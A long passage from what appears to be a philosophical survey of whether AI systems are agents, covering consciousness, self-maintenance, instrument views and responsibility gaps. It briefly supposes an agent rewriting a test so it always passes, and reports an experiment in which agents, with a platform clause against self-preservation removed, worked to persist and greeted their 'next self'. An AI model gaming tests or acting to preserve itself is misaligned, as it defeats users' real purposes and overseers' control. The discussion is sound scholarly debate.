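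Her central argument is that a being without feelings can't understand moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it did so for the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain and doesn't know what she is complaining about. Véliz thinks we must have felt some pain to understand someone else's, though not the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. In her view, a thing that feels nothing can't value anything. Its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, so it can't act for moral reasons.

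In places she goes further and suggests that a zombie's goals aren't its own, because it can't feel that it approves of them. But Frankfurt's wanton doesn't endorse his desires either, and he still acts on them. Without an additional argument, the lack of felt approval is a reason to doubt that a zombie governs itself, but not that it can act.

She also writes that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. This fairly described the software she was discussing, such as programs that select job applicants. It is less clear how it applies to the failing-test agent, which may well change its plan if the programmer types an objection. Véliz could answer that the objection is only more input. She would then need to explain why it is more than input to a person, and she would presumably say that a person can feel its pull.

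In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Behdadi and Munthe propose that we stop asking whether machines are really moral agents and ask instead how far to include them in the ways people hold one another responsible. Véliz finds this unsatisfying. She thinks whether machines are moral agents affects what we should do, mainly because blaming a machine may let the people who built it escape blame.

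### Semler on moral agency without consciousness

Semler (2025) argues for the opposite conclusion to Véliz's in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised. Semler imagines a robot built a hundred years from now. It has beliefs, desires and intentions, uses moral concepts, and understands and responds to moral reasons, but it isn't conscious. She argues that such a robot is possible in principle and would be a moral agent.

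As we saw, she argues that the robot could act. To argue that it could also have moral concepts, she considers a blind woman who knows that blue tends to calm people and can work out why red might suggest anger. It would be odd to say that this woman has no concept of red. Similarly, the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. If it believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right, and helped for that reason, it would have acted for a moral reason.

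Moral understanding is a harder case. Semler uses Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these obviously requires feeling. Semler also argues, against Véliz, that having a little experience of one's own doesn't explain moral understanding. Mel doesn't learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness, and we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine its suffering.

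Véliz has a good answer to the octopus example, which is that we may grasp why an octopus's pain matters because we know what is bad about our own, even if the two feel quite different. Semler admits that everyone in her examples is conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims mainly to have shifted the burden of proof. She seems to be right about action, since her opponents have yet to say what feeling adds to it. The arguments about moral understanding are more evenly balanced.

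The thesis also separates the ability to do wrong from responsibility for it, which the phrase "moral agent" tends to conflate. Semler argues that a being can do wrong if it acts intentionally and has moral concepts, but that it is responsible for the wrong only if it can also respond to moral reasons and understand them. So a machine could do wrong without being a proper target of blame.

But Semler doesn't think such machines exist yet. She examines language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning, and concludes that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so aren't agents at all. She and Himma's followers may therefore agree about present systems, but her conclusion could change with better evidence about what goes on inside the machines, even if nobody ever finds out whether they feel.

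### What we could owe an agent that feels nothing

A moral patient is anything to which we can owe something. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a patient, but Semler's robot might be an exception. If being a patient requires feeling, you could not wrong the robot by breaking a promise to it, even though it could wrong you by breaking a promise to you.

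The case for owing something to an agent that can't feel begins with harms that people never feel. A novelist leaves her only manuscript with a friend and emigrates. The friend burns it, and she dies years later, contented, believing it is safe. She badly wanted the book to survive, and many people would say the fire made her life go worse. If a thwarted desire can be bad for someone who never feels the loss, it isn't obvious why only those who can feel could be harmed this way. Semler mentions a version of this challenge by the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who asks why only conscious beings could have welfare if some of what makes a life go well isn't experience.

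Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply this reasoning to machines in *AI Wellbeing*. They argue that, on leading theories of mind, some agents built from language models plausibly already have beliefs and desires. If satisfying or frustrating desires makes a life go better or worse, things could go well or badly for these agents whether or not they are conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, is more cautious. It describes "robust agency", which involves pursuing goals by means such as planning and reasoning, as a possible route to moral standing alongside consciousness. It argues that there is a realistic chance AI systems will have robust agency in the near future, and that this chance is enough to justify preparing now.

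The usual reply is that nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing. Torrance's *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics* defends a view of this kind, in which a being's moral standing is closely tied to its capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering. The novelist never felt her loss, but she had loved the book and would have grieved for it. If someone halts the agent before its failing test passes, the programmer may be annoyed, but on this view the agent has lost nothing.

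Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's defenders can answer that something matters to an agent if the agent wants it and takes it into account in deciding what to do. But a chess program takes the safety of its king into account, and we have no duty to let it win. If they reply that the program has no real desires, or that its agency is too simple, they need to explain why more planning and reasoning, without any feeling, would give us a duty to respect an agent's goals. It is much easier to see why pain would make that difference, because pain is bad for whoever feels it. Until someone gives that explanation, we could accept that the failing-test agent acts without owing it anything.

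## Agency as something only living things have

A bacterium swimming towards sugar seems to have more at stake than the failing-test agent, even though few people suppose that bacteria feel anything. The bacterium will fall apart if it goes without food for long, while the agent is unharmed however many tests it fails. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference matters more to agency than consciousness or intelligence does. On their view, an agent is something that keeps itself in existence by what it does, and so far only living things do that.

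### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words like "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They begin with a description nearly everyone could accept: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. They then identify three conditions a system must meet to fit that description.

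One of their conditions is individuality, which means that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, not just be treated as one thing for someone's convenience. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because we group them together. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, we would have to ask what makes the observer a single thing, and the same question would recur endlessly.

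Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. This can't just be a matter of who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird is doing something although the wind carries it. It can't just be a matter of how the body moves either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in much the same way. The diver, though, brought about the conditions under which she fell. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as three equations, in which S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q stands for the conditions under which they affect each other:

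dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

The top two lines are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on the other. The asymmetry is in the bottom line, where the agent's own state alters some of the conditions for a limited time. The diver's muscles take her off solid ground, and different forces then govern what happens to her. One weakness, which Barandiaran and colleagues admit, is that the modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

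The remaining condition is normativity, which means the agent must have its own standard by which what it does can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's body, but they aren't actions, because they don't serve any of the patient's norms. An agent can fail to meet its norms, unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

### The bacterium

These conditions lead to a more exact definition. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that each would run down without the others. The network needs certain things from its surroundings and adjusts its exchanges with those surroundings in ways that help keep it going.

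*E. coli* satisfies this definition without needing a mind. Its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell has individuality because it produces its own boundary. The reactions also give it norms, since sugar keeps them going and some other chemicals would stop them. Some places are therefore better for the cell than others, whether or not anyone is watching. It meets the asymmetry condition because it controls its own tumbling by changing how often its flagella, the filaments that drive it, reverse direction.

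The same cell isn't always acting. When water seeps through its membrane, the cell isn't controlling the exchange, even if it benefits. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close, the kitten gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the one acting. So the definition applies to a thing in a particular exchange with its surroundings, and a creature can be an agent in one exchange and not in another.

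### From metabolism to habits

Most of what people do has little to do with staying alive, and some actions, such as smoking or going on hunger strike, work against it. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that metabolism is only one kind of self-sustaining network, and that habits can form another. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe people as meshes of habits that assert their identity by acting. One of them uses himself as an example. He thinks of himself as a philosopher, so he struggles to get his sentences about GPT right, although no biological need depends on them.

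When a woman runs every evening, each run makes the next one easier, and the habit will fade if she skips too many. Running and her other habits, such as going to bed early and meeting her running friends, support each other. If she stays on the sofa, her body will survive, but she falls short of a standard that comes from the life she has built. A smoking habit can sustain itself in the same way while harming the body, so the norms of a habit can conflict with those of the body.

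This makes the theory much more plausible for people, but it also loosens the tie to biology. If habits can do for a person what chemical reactions do for a cell, perhaps something in a machine could do it too. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, and say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that their conditions don't mention being alive, and uses this approach to argue that some systems with people as parts can be autonomous agents. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts a strong view, which ties autonomy to an organism producing itself through metabolism, with a softer one that allows artificial kinds of self-maintenance. Only the strong view requires, as a matter of principle, that agents be alive.

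### Why language models fail the conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks individuality because people build, run and maintain it, and its own activity does nothing to sustain it. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the trained network, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it computes.

They think the model also lacks norms of its own, because nothing it does puts its existence at risk and the measure of error used in training comes from outside. Its output has a purposeful structure because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from. Further training keeps the output within limits that suit people, but on this account none of these purposes belongs to the model.

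A language model partly meets the asymmetry condition. It waits for a prompt and responds, but its output also becomes part of its next input, and Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that running it in a loop with tools increases its influence. The agent working on the failing test does quite well here, because it chooses which file to open and when to run the test, and each choice affects what it has to deal with next. It falls short because no part of it would stop existing if the test never passed.

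They also concede that this verdict depends on what one takes a mind to be. Someone who thinks having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world can readily count language models as agents. Their reply is that an action, unlike a mere output, needs a purpose. That is fair, but it takes a further argument to show that purposes require self-maintenance.

To describe what the models do instead, they distinguish operations from actions. An operation is a series of events that an outside observer can interpret as leading to a result, whereas an agent defines its own action. They use "task" for anything that can be a person's action or a machine's operation. Fixing the delivery-date bug is a task that would be an action if the programmer did it and is an operation when the AI agent does it. They call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". It is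 an interlocutor because it can hold up its side of a conversation and because it goes between people and the store of human writing.

Some of what they wrote in 2024 is out of date. They reported that language-model agents scored far below humans on tests of extended tasks, and that small errors piled up, so that an agent following a cake recipe with 98 per cent accuracy might still add eggshells to the mixture and put it in the fridge. In their 2025 revision, they say that tools and agent software have raised scores significantly. In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues observe that coding agents now carry out long, multi-step tasks, but regard this as automation rather than autonomy.

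Barandiaran and Almendros noted that answering a prompt doesn't change the trained network. This is still true of the network in the failing-test agent, but the agent as a whole does have a memory, in its running text and saved notes. They compared GPT to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison doesn't help their case much, since Leonard can act without forming new memories.

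Their main argument doesn't need these remarks, because their model agent, a bacterium, would score nothing on any of the tests and has hardly any memory. But they do use one claim about performance, presenting a chatbot's failure to notice its own mistakes as evidence that it has no norms. The failing-test agent does notice that its repair hasn't worked, and it tries something else. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a reply, which is that language models have no standards of success of their own and must rely on outside signals to evaluate their output. But the human programmer also relies on an outside signal when she runs the test to find out whether her repair worked. Defenders would do better to argue that success makes no difference to the agent than that the agent can't detect failure.

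Barandiaran has kept to his conclusion. According to Facal, he described current AI at the May 2026 symposium as intelligence without agency, reversing the philosopher Luciano Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence". In their earlier work, he and Almendros argue that this intelligence is largely the collective intelligence of the people whose writing was used in training. They leave open whether a genuine digital agent might one day exist.

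### Small worlds and large ones

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even inside a robot. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

An organism continually makes its own parts, and Jaeger argues that its most basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on doing so. People supply an algorithm's instructions, data and measure of success, so in his view it always works on someone else's behalf. He adds that computer engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, and a program can be moved from one computer to another. In an organism the two are inseparable, since a cell uses its genes to build the machinery that reads them.

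Jaeger's most distinctive argument concerns relevance. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. A fox that hears a rustle has to work out whether it matters before it can decide what to do, and it has no list of possibilities to choose from. An algorithm works in a small world made up entirely of well-defined data. It may find very subtle patterns, but Jaeger thinks it can't go beyond the data to judge whether it has framed the problem properly.

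The failing-test agent gives some reason to doubt this. It found that leap years and a second table of month lengths were relevant, though the programmer's instruction mentioned neither. Jaeger could reply that the agent drew on patterns left by programmers who had already worked out what tends to matter in such cases. No doubt it did, but people also learn much of what they know about relevance from others.

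Jaeger also seems to confuse the symbols a system uses with the problems it faces. English has only 26 letters, all well defined, yet we can use them to state problems that nobody knows how to make precise. A bacterium can detect only a limited range of chemicals, but Jaeger doesn't conclude that it lives in a small world. He could answer that the bacterium makes its own detectors and will die if they pick out the wrong things. That difference may be important, but it concerns self-maintenance, so the argument from relevance depends on the one about goals.

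### Machines that have to keep themselves going

If agency depends on self-maintenance, we should consider a machine that has to maintain itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is far from being such a machine. Its motor and casing will last for years unused in a cupboard, and its designers wrote the rule that makes it dock.

A hypothetical robot in a desert has parts that wear out within days. It finds metal and fuel, makes replacement parts, and uses them to repair the equipment that makes the parts. If it stopped, the robot and its equipment would soon fall apart. By the 2009 definition this robot would be an agent, though it might be far less clever than the failing-test agent. It wouldn't matter that people designed it, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent's development may depend heavily on other agents. They require that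 its present organisation generates its norms. Supporters of the strong view might still object that repairing a body isn't the same as having a metabolism, but it is hard to see why the chemistry should matter if the organisation is the same.

Nobody has built that robot, but OpenLife attempts something similar in software. Masumori and colleagues ran six language-model agents for about twelve weeks in 2026, with internet access and no assigned task. Using the language model uses up part of an agent's budget, and the researchers treat running out as death. They cite the 2009 conditions and hope to learn whether agents like these can persist in the real world.

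Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep, because the software woke it every five minutes. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name "sami" and rewrote the file that describes who it is, including a greeting for "the next self who wakes up". When mass posting drew little response and someone dismissed it as "slop", the agents changed strategy, for instance by writing less and focusing on relationships. The researchers also report the first outside income the agents earned for themselves.

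This is adaptive behaviour, but it isn't clear that the agents were trying to survive for their own sake. The researchers had removed or reversed some of the platform's default settings, including a clause against self-preservation. They didn't tell the agents in the instructions that this was an experiment on artificial life, but they didn't hide it either, and several agents discussed the research. People also created the agents' accounts and repaired faults. Masumori and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment, and don't claim to have created artificial life.

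The agents' budget also differs from a cell's metabolism, because a starving cell breaks down and adding sugar later won't revive it. When an OpenLife agent runs out of money, its files stay on the disk and the language model is unharmed, so someone could presumably add money and restart it. The agents come closer to the definition in their habits. Their software keeps reweighting and pruning their memories, and they rewrite the descriptions of themselves that shape what they do next. This is a little like the runner, whose running lasts only as long as she keeps it up.

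Suppose engineers made the agents more fragile by deleting every file that an agent hadn't rewritten within a day. The agent would then have to work constantly to preserve itself, but it would be strange if a deletion timer could turn a tool into an agent. Defenders can say that the timer is an external constraint, like the container that gives a gas its shape, whereas a cell decays because of what it is made of. That seems right about the timer, but it also means that fragility isn't enough for agency, and that the danger has to come from how the thing is organised.

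### Does fragility explain goals?

A candle flame is also fragile and keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it isn't trying to do anything. The 2009 definition can exclude the flame because it doesn't adjust its exchange with its surroundings when its fuel runs low. But that suggests the bacterium may have a goal because it makes such adjustments, and its fragility may only explain why the goal is useful.

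A chemist could make a substance that fits the bacterium's sugar detectors but has no food value. If the detectors alone control its swimming, the bacterium will swim towards this substance as readily as it swims towards sugar. Its need for food may explain why its ancestors evolved the detectors, but plays no part in steering it now. In some bacteria, swimming could instead depend on how well their metabolism is working. Such a bacterium would not be drawn to the substance, and its need for food would help to explain where it goes. Barandiaran and colleagues use this sort of bacterium as their example. They list as an unsolved problem how to treat reflexes and other mechanisms that help an organism but work independently of the rest of it.

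Another objection is that fragility explains hunger and thirst well but explains much less about desires unrelated to survival. If a woman learned that nothing could ever kill or injure her, she would probably stop worrying about traffic, but she would still want to visit her sister. Defenders can reply that her identity as a loving sister remains at risk even if her body doesn't. But if that counts as fragility, then anyone who wants anything is fragile, because they could fail to get it or stop being someone who wants it. Fragility would then be a consequence of having goals and couldn't explain where they come from.

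### Why the source of a norm should matter

People follow many norms they didn't create. A new employee learns the office rules from her boss and can follow them on her first morning. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from society, but they say the individual must internalise them and be affected in some way by success or failure. If the employee breaks the rules, she may feel embarrassed, lose her job, or come to think of herself as careless. Nothing comparable seems to happen to the failing-test agent.

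Defenders also have a more general reason to care where norms come from. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. If we called something an agent whenever an observer could pick out a state it seems to prefer, we couldn't distinguish its own norms from functions its users impose. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that leaves the room at 15 fails only by its users' standard, while a cell that can't find food fails by its own, whatever any observer thinks.

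That is a good argument against leaving everything to the observer, but self-maintenance may not be the only alternative. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* describes control systems that continually compare their state with a target and correct the difference. The target is physically present in the system and affects what it does, regardless of who chose it. So there can be a fact about what the system is steering towards even if getting there doesn't matter to the system. Defenders of the self-maintenance view will say that the target is just another cause of the machine's behaviour until someone interprets it as a target. But a cell's chemistry is also just a set of causes until we describe some of its effects as good for the cell, and a critic could ask why dying should count as the cell's failure rather than just its end.

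Survival is also too broad a standard to settle what a creature is aiming at. Finding sugar, avoiding poison and resting all help the bacterium survive, so we can't tell from its need to survive which of them it is doing now. We have to look at what controls its swimming. We can look for the same sort of control in the agent working on the failing test, by checking whether some state inside it steers its edits towards a passing test. The answer doesn't depend on whether the agent would suffer if the test failed.

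## Machines as instruments of human purposes

Even if engineers found a state inside the failing-test agent that steers its edits towards a passing test, a critic could still say that the aim belongs to the programmer, since she typed the instruction and the agent would have done nothing without it. A hammer is for driving nails only because people make and use hammers for that. We can call a goal derived if a thing has it only because someone designed it or uses it for that purpose. If all of a machine's goals are derived, the critic might conclude that whenever a machine does something, a person is acting and the machine is her tool.

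### Natural things and artefacts

The idea goes back to the Aristotelian contrast that Korosec-Serfaty drew on at the IVADO symposium. An acorn grows into an oak by its own nature, whereas planks become a table because a carpenter wants to make one.

According to Facal, Korosec-Serfaty also argued that neither good performance nor access to a system's internal properties is enough to establish genuine agency. She added that human judgement is an accountable activity, which people can justify and defend. When a doctor orders a scan, her patient can ask why, and she has to defend her decision. A program might order the same scan and print the same reasons, but a regulator couldn't hold it accountable by removing it from the medical register.

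But the line between nature and craft isn't sharp. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, and a trained collie herds on command, but it is still acting. Defenders can answer that dogs wanted to eat and chase things before anyone used those desires, while the failing-test agent wanted nothing beforehand. That difference is real, but it is about what else the thing wants, not whether people made it.

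### Johnson's landmine

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computer systems are "moral entities" but not moral agents. She takes five conditions from standard accounts of action: an agent has mental states, including an "intending to act"; the agent's body moves; the mental states cause the movement; the movement has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. The last condition shows that she means morally significant actions, since an action such as whistling alone on a hill need not affect anyone else.

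Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states. She says that even if we called some of a computer's states mental, it would have no "intending to act", because that comes from freedom. In her example, two men, John and Jack, have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, and each sees a gun. John shoots Mary and Jack doesn't, because only John formed the intending to act, and he formed it freely.

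Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Her opponents suggest that neural networks might have it too, since their behaviour isn't always predictable. She replies that we have no way of knowing whether a machine's unpredictability is like ours in the way that matters morally. But if we can't know, she isn't entitled to her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

Johnson's account of what machines do instead is more convincing. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. Nobody intended to kill that child, and nobody was operating the mine. But the mine differs from a falling rock because a designer built it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose to put it there. Johnson thinks the designer, the user and the artefact jointly produce the result. She calls artefacts moral entities because their makers' intentions are built into how they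 behave. Brey (2014) has a similar category, "moral factors", for things that make a moral difference without being moral agents.

Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them, improving its methods as it goes. Eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks this changes nothing, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn", and the people who released it took a risk with something they didn't understand. She is surely right about the risk. But children also learn as their brains equip them to, and we don't conclude that someone else is acting when they use what they learned.

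Schreiber (2024) goes to the other extreme in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, treating AI systems as "actants" rather than mere instruments because they affect their surroundings. By that standard, the landmine would seem to be an actant too.

### The octopus's arm

The failing-test agent works much more independently than a landmine. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that even a lot of independence doesn't make something an agent. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches food, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004 that something is an artificial agent if it interacts with its environment, operates without direct outside control and adapts. The arm does all three, but the agent fetching the food is the whole octopus.

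If a severed octopus arm picked up some food and curled exactly as it would have on the living animal, it could be fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching. We can call the movement fetching only when we see it bring food to the octopus's mouth. Similarly, Figà-Talamanca thinks a self-driving car's software is driving only because someone wants to go somewhere. Otherwise it is just processing information about routes. In his view, an agent needs "functional unity", meaning it both generates its goals and pursues them. The arm only pursues goals, so the agent is the whole octopus.

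He considers the objection that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of sailing the ship. He answers that we can see a sailor steering or making calculations as doing something intentional even if we watch him in isolation, but we can't see a compass that way.

The failing-test agent seems more like the sailor. Someone who saw a record of its edits and test runs, without the programmer's instruction, would soon guess its goal. So the comparison with the arm has to rest on the claim that the agent didn't generate that goal. Figà-Talamanca doesn't think this rules out machine agency permanently, and he allows that several AI systems working together might one day have functional unity.

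### Where people get their goals

People don't generate their goals from nothing either. Nobody decides to feel hungry, to be afraid of falling or to love her children. Some of these desires come from our genes, others from upbringing, and much of what adults do at work begins with an instruction. If a goal had to originate with you to be yours, you would have no goals and would never act. But people do act, so a goal can be your own even if it came from outside. This is the reasoning behind Sebo's warning against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans.

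Defenders of the instrument view could reply that evolution has no purposes, so a hungry woman isn't serving anyone else's plan, whereas the programmer wanted the test to pass and used the agent to get that result. But parents who want a musician in the family sometimes raise a daughter to love the violin. If she still practises every evening at thirty, with nobody making her, the love of music is hers, even though her parents planned it.

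The agent's goal also differs from the hammer's. Nothing in a hammer steers it towards nails. But once the programmer has typed her instruction, she can leave, and if the engineers are right about that inner state, it will keep directing the work towards a passing test. That target can even conflict with her purpose, which is to give customers correct delivery dates. If the agent rewrote the test so that it always passed, it would meet the target but defeat her purpose. How often systems depart from what people wanted is a separate factual question, but the possibility shows that the target inside the machine is not the same as the programmer's purpose.

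The best reply is that people can examine the attitudes and goals they were given and disown them. A man whose parents taught him to despise his neighbours' religion may come to see this as a prejudice and try to get rid of it. The violinist could ask herself whether she plays only to please her parents, and quit if she does. Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving even when he gives in to it. The failing-test agent has shown no such ability to examine and disown its instruction, so defenders of the instrument view will say that the goal remains the programmer's.

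This rejoinder identifies a real difference between the programmer and the agent, but accepting it means that a goal's origin no longer matters, only what its owner can do about it. A machine that could examine its goals and reject some of them for good reasons would have goals of its own, even if people had given it every one. The rejoinder would also exclude too much if we used it to test whether something acts. A cat can't disown its desire to catch a bird, but it still acts when it stalks one.

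### Junior partners and police dogs

Nyholm (2017) takes a middle position in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, arguing that machines act, but only in a subordinate role within human activities. A self-driving car pursues a destination using a model of its surroundings, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can take over or stop it. Nyholm considers this a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but the passenger chose the destination, and designers and lawmakers set the rules.

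Nyholm compares the car to a small girl whose father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly. He thinks the two of them are acting together, even if she does nearly all the raking. If she were playing with her toys while her parents kept an eye on her, she would be acting on her own.

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) doubts that a self-driving car and its passenger are doing anything together. He points out that two people who happen to walk side by side aren't going for a walk together unless they share an intention. On Bratman's account, each must intend that they take the walk, and that they do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this must be common knowledge between them. A car can do its job of getting to the address without intending that it and its passenger drive home together.

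Köhler suggests that we use these machines as instruments, the way police use dogs to find drugs and riders use horses to travel. Dogs and horses are agents. When a police dog searches a suitcase, the handler is using the dog, but the dog is searching. This seems right, and it undermines the inference from "it is only a tool" to "it doesn't act". A defender who shows that the programmer uses the failing-test agent as a tool still has to show that the agent isn't acting.

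### Responsibility gaps

The instrument view is attractive partly because it keeps people answerable for what their machines do. People choose to build and use machines, can take more or less care in doing so, and can explain themselves and make amends afterwards. But they don't always agree about who should answer for a machine. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. That May a man died when his Tesla hit a truck while on autopilot. As Nyholm recounts, Tesla expressed sympathy and emphasised that the customer is always in control and responsible.

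A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and it seems that somebody ought to be responsible, but nobody is. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would create such gaps because the programmers can't fully predict or control what the weapon will do, the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine it, and holding the weapon responsible makes no sense when it can't suffer from punishment. John Danaher added that people would still want to punish someone but would find no suitable target, which he called a retribution gap.

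Nyholm thinks such gaps are rarer than these arguments suggest, because unpredictability alone doesn't excuse people. If you choose to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising program, you are responsible for the harm it does, even though you couldn't have predicted it. He also imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so we hold the adult responsible. With a machine, we should ask who was supervising it, who could have stopped it, whose preferences it was following, and who understood roughly how it worked.

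The answers may be different people. The owner of a self-driving car chooses where it goes, but the company that updates its software largely decides how it gets there. Nyholm doesn't try to settle how to divide the responsibility between them. Figà-Talamanca sees a related difficulty in the programs that choose what people see on social media. Such a program finds posts for the user and also collects information about her for the company, so it is unclear whose tool it is. Nyholm also accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a machine altogether.

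On Köhler's view, we can start from the rules we already have for working animals. A breeder who sells police dogs must train them properly and warn buyers of the risks, and handlers must protect bystanders. If they fail in these duties and the dog bites someone, they are to blame. If everyone took all reasonable care and the dog still bit someone, perhaps nobody is to blame, as with many other accidents. So we shouldn't assume that every responsibility gap is a problem.

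None of these ways of holding people responsible depends on denying that machines act. An officer is answerable for her orders even though the soldiers who carry them out are also acting. Véliz's worry that people might escape responsibility by blaming their machines is a reason to keep holding those people responsible, but it isn't evidence about whether the machines act.

### Acting without being to blame

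In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses two lists of conditions from List and Pettit's *Group Agency* to distinguish agents from fit targets of blame. An agent must have representations, goals and the capacity to act on them, which is much like Martin's definition. To be a fit target of blame, a system must also face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them.

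Suppose the failing-test agent introduces a mistake, and a customer's medicine arrives a day late. The agent may meet all the conditions on the first list, but if it couldn't have known that the shop sells medicine, it couldn't have judged what was at stake. Dai argues that even a system that can represent complex moral judgements may lack the control that responsibility requires.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two ways of relating to someone who has done something bad. If a friend breaks a promise, you normally take the participant stance. You treat her as someone who owes you an explanation or an apology, and you may resent what she did or forgive it. On the objective stance, you think about how to manage, treat or avoid someone. Parents largely take this stance toward a toddler who throws a phone into the bath, even though they don't doubt that he threw it.

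The programmer will probably take the objective stance towards her AI agent. If the agent ruins a file, it may well apologize, but she will restore the file and restrict what it can edit. Facal reports that Alexis Morin-Martel, a philosopher at McGill University, was more worried about how we might come to treat people. As machines become harder to tell apart from humans, we may start to suspect that whoever we are talking to isn't a genuine agent. He calls this "agentic distrust". For instance, a customer who mistakes a support clerk for a chatbot may treat her as an obstacle.

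Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argues that some machines couldn't be blameworthy, however well they reasoned. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada considers a simple learner with a reward function, a rule that assigns points to outcomes, in this case ten for cheese and none for grapes. The learner gradually works out how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and chooses accordingly. It might end up with grapes through a slip or because it mistakenly expected cheese, but otherwise it will always go for the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement.

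If the reward function favours something wicked over something good, the learner can't knowingly and competently choose the good option or learn to value it. Sripada concludes that the learner isn't morally responsible for choosing the wicked one.

He considers several ways of avoiding this conclusion. Giving the learner a bigger world to explore doesn't change its goal, and adding randomness only makes it harder to predict. We could add a second reward function that selects the first, but then the second would be fixed in advance. We could also enable the learner to reason about morality. If its reward function favoured doing whatever morality requires, it could work out that deceiving people is wrong and stop. But a learner whose reward function favoured its own selfish interests could reach the same conclusion and carry on deceiving.

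Sripada argues that experience doesn't correct a bad reward function, even though enough evidence corrects a bad initial guess about how likely something is. The learner's early estimates of what its actions will bring are like the initial guess, and they improve with experience. The reward function is like the standard of accuracy by which we judge guesses, which evidence doesn't change.

Sripada's learner can deliberate, plan and make choices, so his argument is about something that acts but isn't to blame. It applies less neatly to the failing-test agent. Training rewarded some of the model's outputs, but the model receives no reward while it repairs the shop's code, and its aims after training may not exactly match what was rewarded. Arguing instead that the agent isn't to blame because it didn't choose the aims training gave it would be close to an older argument of Galen Strawson's,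 which Sripada wanted to avoid relying on. Strawson argued that you are responsible for what you do only if you are responsible for the desires behind it.

Not everyone will share Sripada's intuition about the wicked learner, either. Some people will excuse a cruel man who has never been able to care about kindness, but others will think he is just the sort of person we should blame.

Sripada thinks it is an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learners too. If we are, his argument also applies to us. The man who gave up his prejudice would have been judging it by a deeper standard that he was also given and couldn't revise. Our ability to disown our goals would then be more limited than defenders of the instrument view suppose. We might have to stop blaming one another, but we wouldn't conclude that people never act.

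## Machine agency as simulation or role play

Sripada grants that his learner makes choices, even if we can't blame it for them. Other critics deny that language models make choices at all. On their view, the failing-test agent only simulates acting, much as a flight simulator simulates flying without taking anyone anywhere.

### When a simulation is the real thing

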